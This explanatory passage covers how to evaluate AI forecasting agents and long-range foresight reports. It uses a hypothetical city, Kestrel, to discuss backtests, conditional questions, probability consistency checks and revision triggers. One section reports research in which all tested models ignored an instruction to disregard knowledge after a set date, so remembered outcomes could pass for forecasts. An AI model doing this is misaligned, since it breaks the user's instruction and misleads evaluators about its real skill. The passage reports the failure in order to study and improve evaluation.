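Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose outcomes were known within months, while a foresight report may look 15 years ahead or more. Hindustan Times notes that the Metaculus Cup, which covers four months, doesn't test forecasts over several years. Skill at predicting next quarter's oil price may not carry over to predicting what happens by 2040.

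Researchers can score forecasts without waiting for events to unfold by giving the agent a past date, asking it to forecast what came next, and comparing its forecast with what happened. The model's training data may already cover those events, so researchers often tell it to ignore anything after a certain date, as in the comparison of AI investment reports with those of professional analysts.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, tested whether models obey an instruction to ignore what they know from after a given date. One prompt gives American economic statistics from spring 2005, sets the current date as 15 May 2005, and tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. The model has to forecast the central bank's interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt has the same statistics and the same 2002 limit, but sets the current date far in the future. A model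 that obeys should give much the same forecasts for both prompts, because it has the same information to work with.

None of the models passed. In one example with the 2005 date, Kimi-K2 forecast a rate of 5.0% and justified this with lessons from the 1990s. The rate did reach 5.0% in May 2006, but we can't tell from the explanation whether the model worked this out or remembered it. Eliseev and Seleznev used one prompt, and another might work better, but a past date in the instructions is not enough by itself.

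Tian and colleagues used only models whose training data ended before the period they had to forecast. They also searched 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for the names of things that appeared later, and found no leaks. People can also let later knowledge into a forecast. Abdelwahed and colleagues started their model from the situation in 2021, but they knew which wars had broken out by the time they finished it. The safest test is still to record the forecasts first and wait for the outcomes, as Csaszar and colleagues did.

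Some statements can't be checked just by waiting. Suppose the Kestrel report says fares will fall by 10% if the city buys 200 driverless buses. If the city never buys them, nobody will find out whether this was right. Even if it buys them and fares fall, the cause may have been a new subsidy.

AI systems also seem weaker on such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can replay a game with one change and see what that change causes, which city planners can't do with Kestrel.

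Other questions may never have an answer because nobody collects the data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The AI put the chance at 7%, partly because the country doesn't routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be impossible to prove.

Good general forecasters can also do badly in a particular field. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and this has repeatedly led them to underestimate AI progress.

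### What a reader can judge on the first day

A reader can find serious faults in a report about 2040 well before 2040. The table lists what they can check now and what they can only learn later.

| Part of the report | On the first day | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Set of scenarios | Whether the present facts are right, and whether the scenarios are consistent and really differ | Which one events are moving towards |
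| Forecast with a date | Whether it has clear rules and a probability that fits past cases | Its Brier score, along with many others |
| Ranking | Whether the author applied the same standard to every item | The share of pairs in the right order |
| "If we do this, that will happen" | Whether the reasoning and comparable cases support it | Perhaps nothing, if the condition is never met |

Arithmetic alone can reveal some impossible forecasts. Suppose the report gives a 40% chance to a scenario in which Kestrel has a new traffic law, cheap sensors and a deal with the drivers' union. Elsewhere it puts the chance of the union deal at 30%. The whole scenario can't be more likely than one of its necessary parts, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Adding vivid details can make a scenario more convincing, even though it never makes the scenario more likely.

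Readers can also get a second forecast cheaply. Hindustan Times reports that superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. If the report gives the traffic law a 70% chance and an outside system that hasn't seen the report gives it 25%, the reader should look at the reasons for both before relying on either.

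An agent's skill is easier to measure than a single report's. Before ordering a report on Kestrel, the city could use software like that of Bosse and colleagues to write 300 transport questions that will have answers within three months, then ask the agent for a probability on each. If the agent scored badly, the city would have a good reason to choose another. A good score would at least show that the agent understands the subject today, though not that it can forecast 15 years ahead.

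The city can agree now on what would make it reconsider the long-range parts. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Kestrel's planners might decide to reopen their plan if the trial buses still need attendants at the end of 2028.
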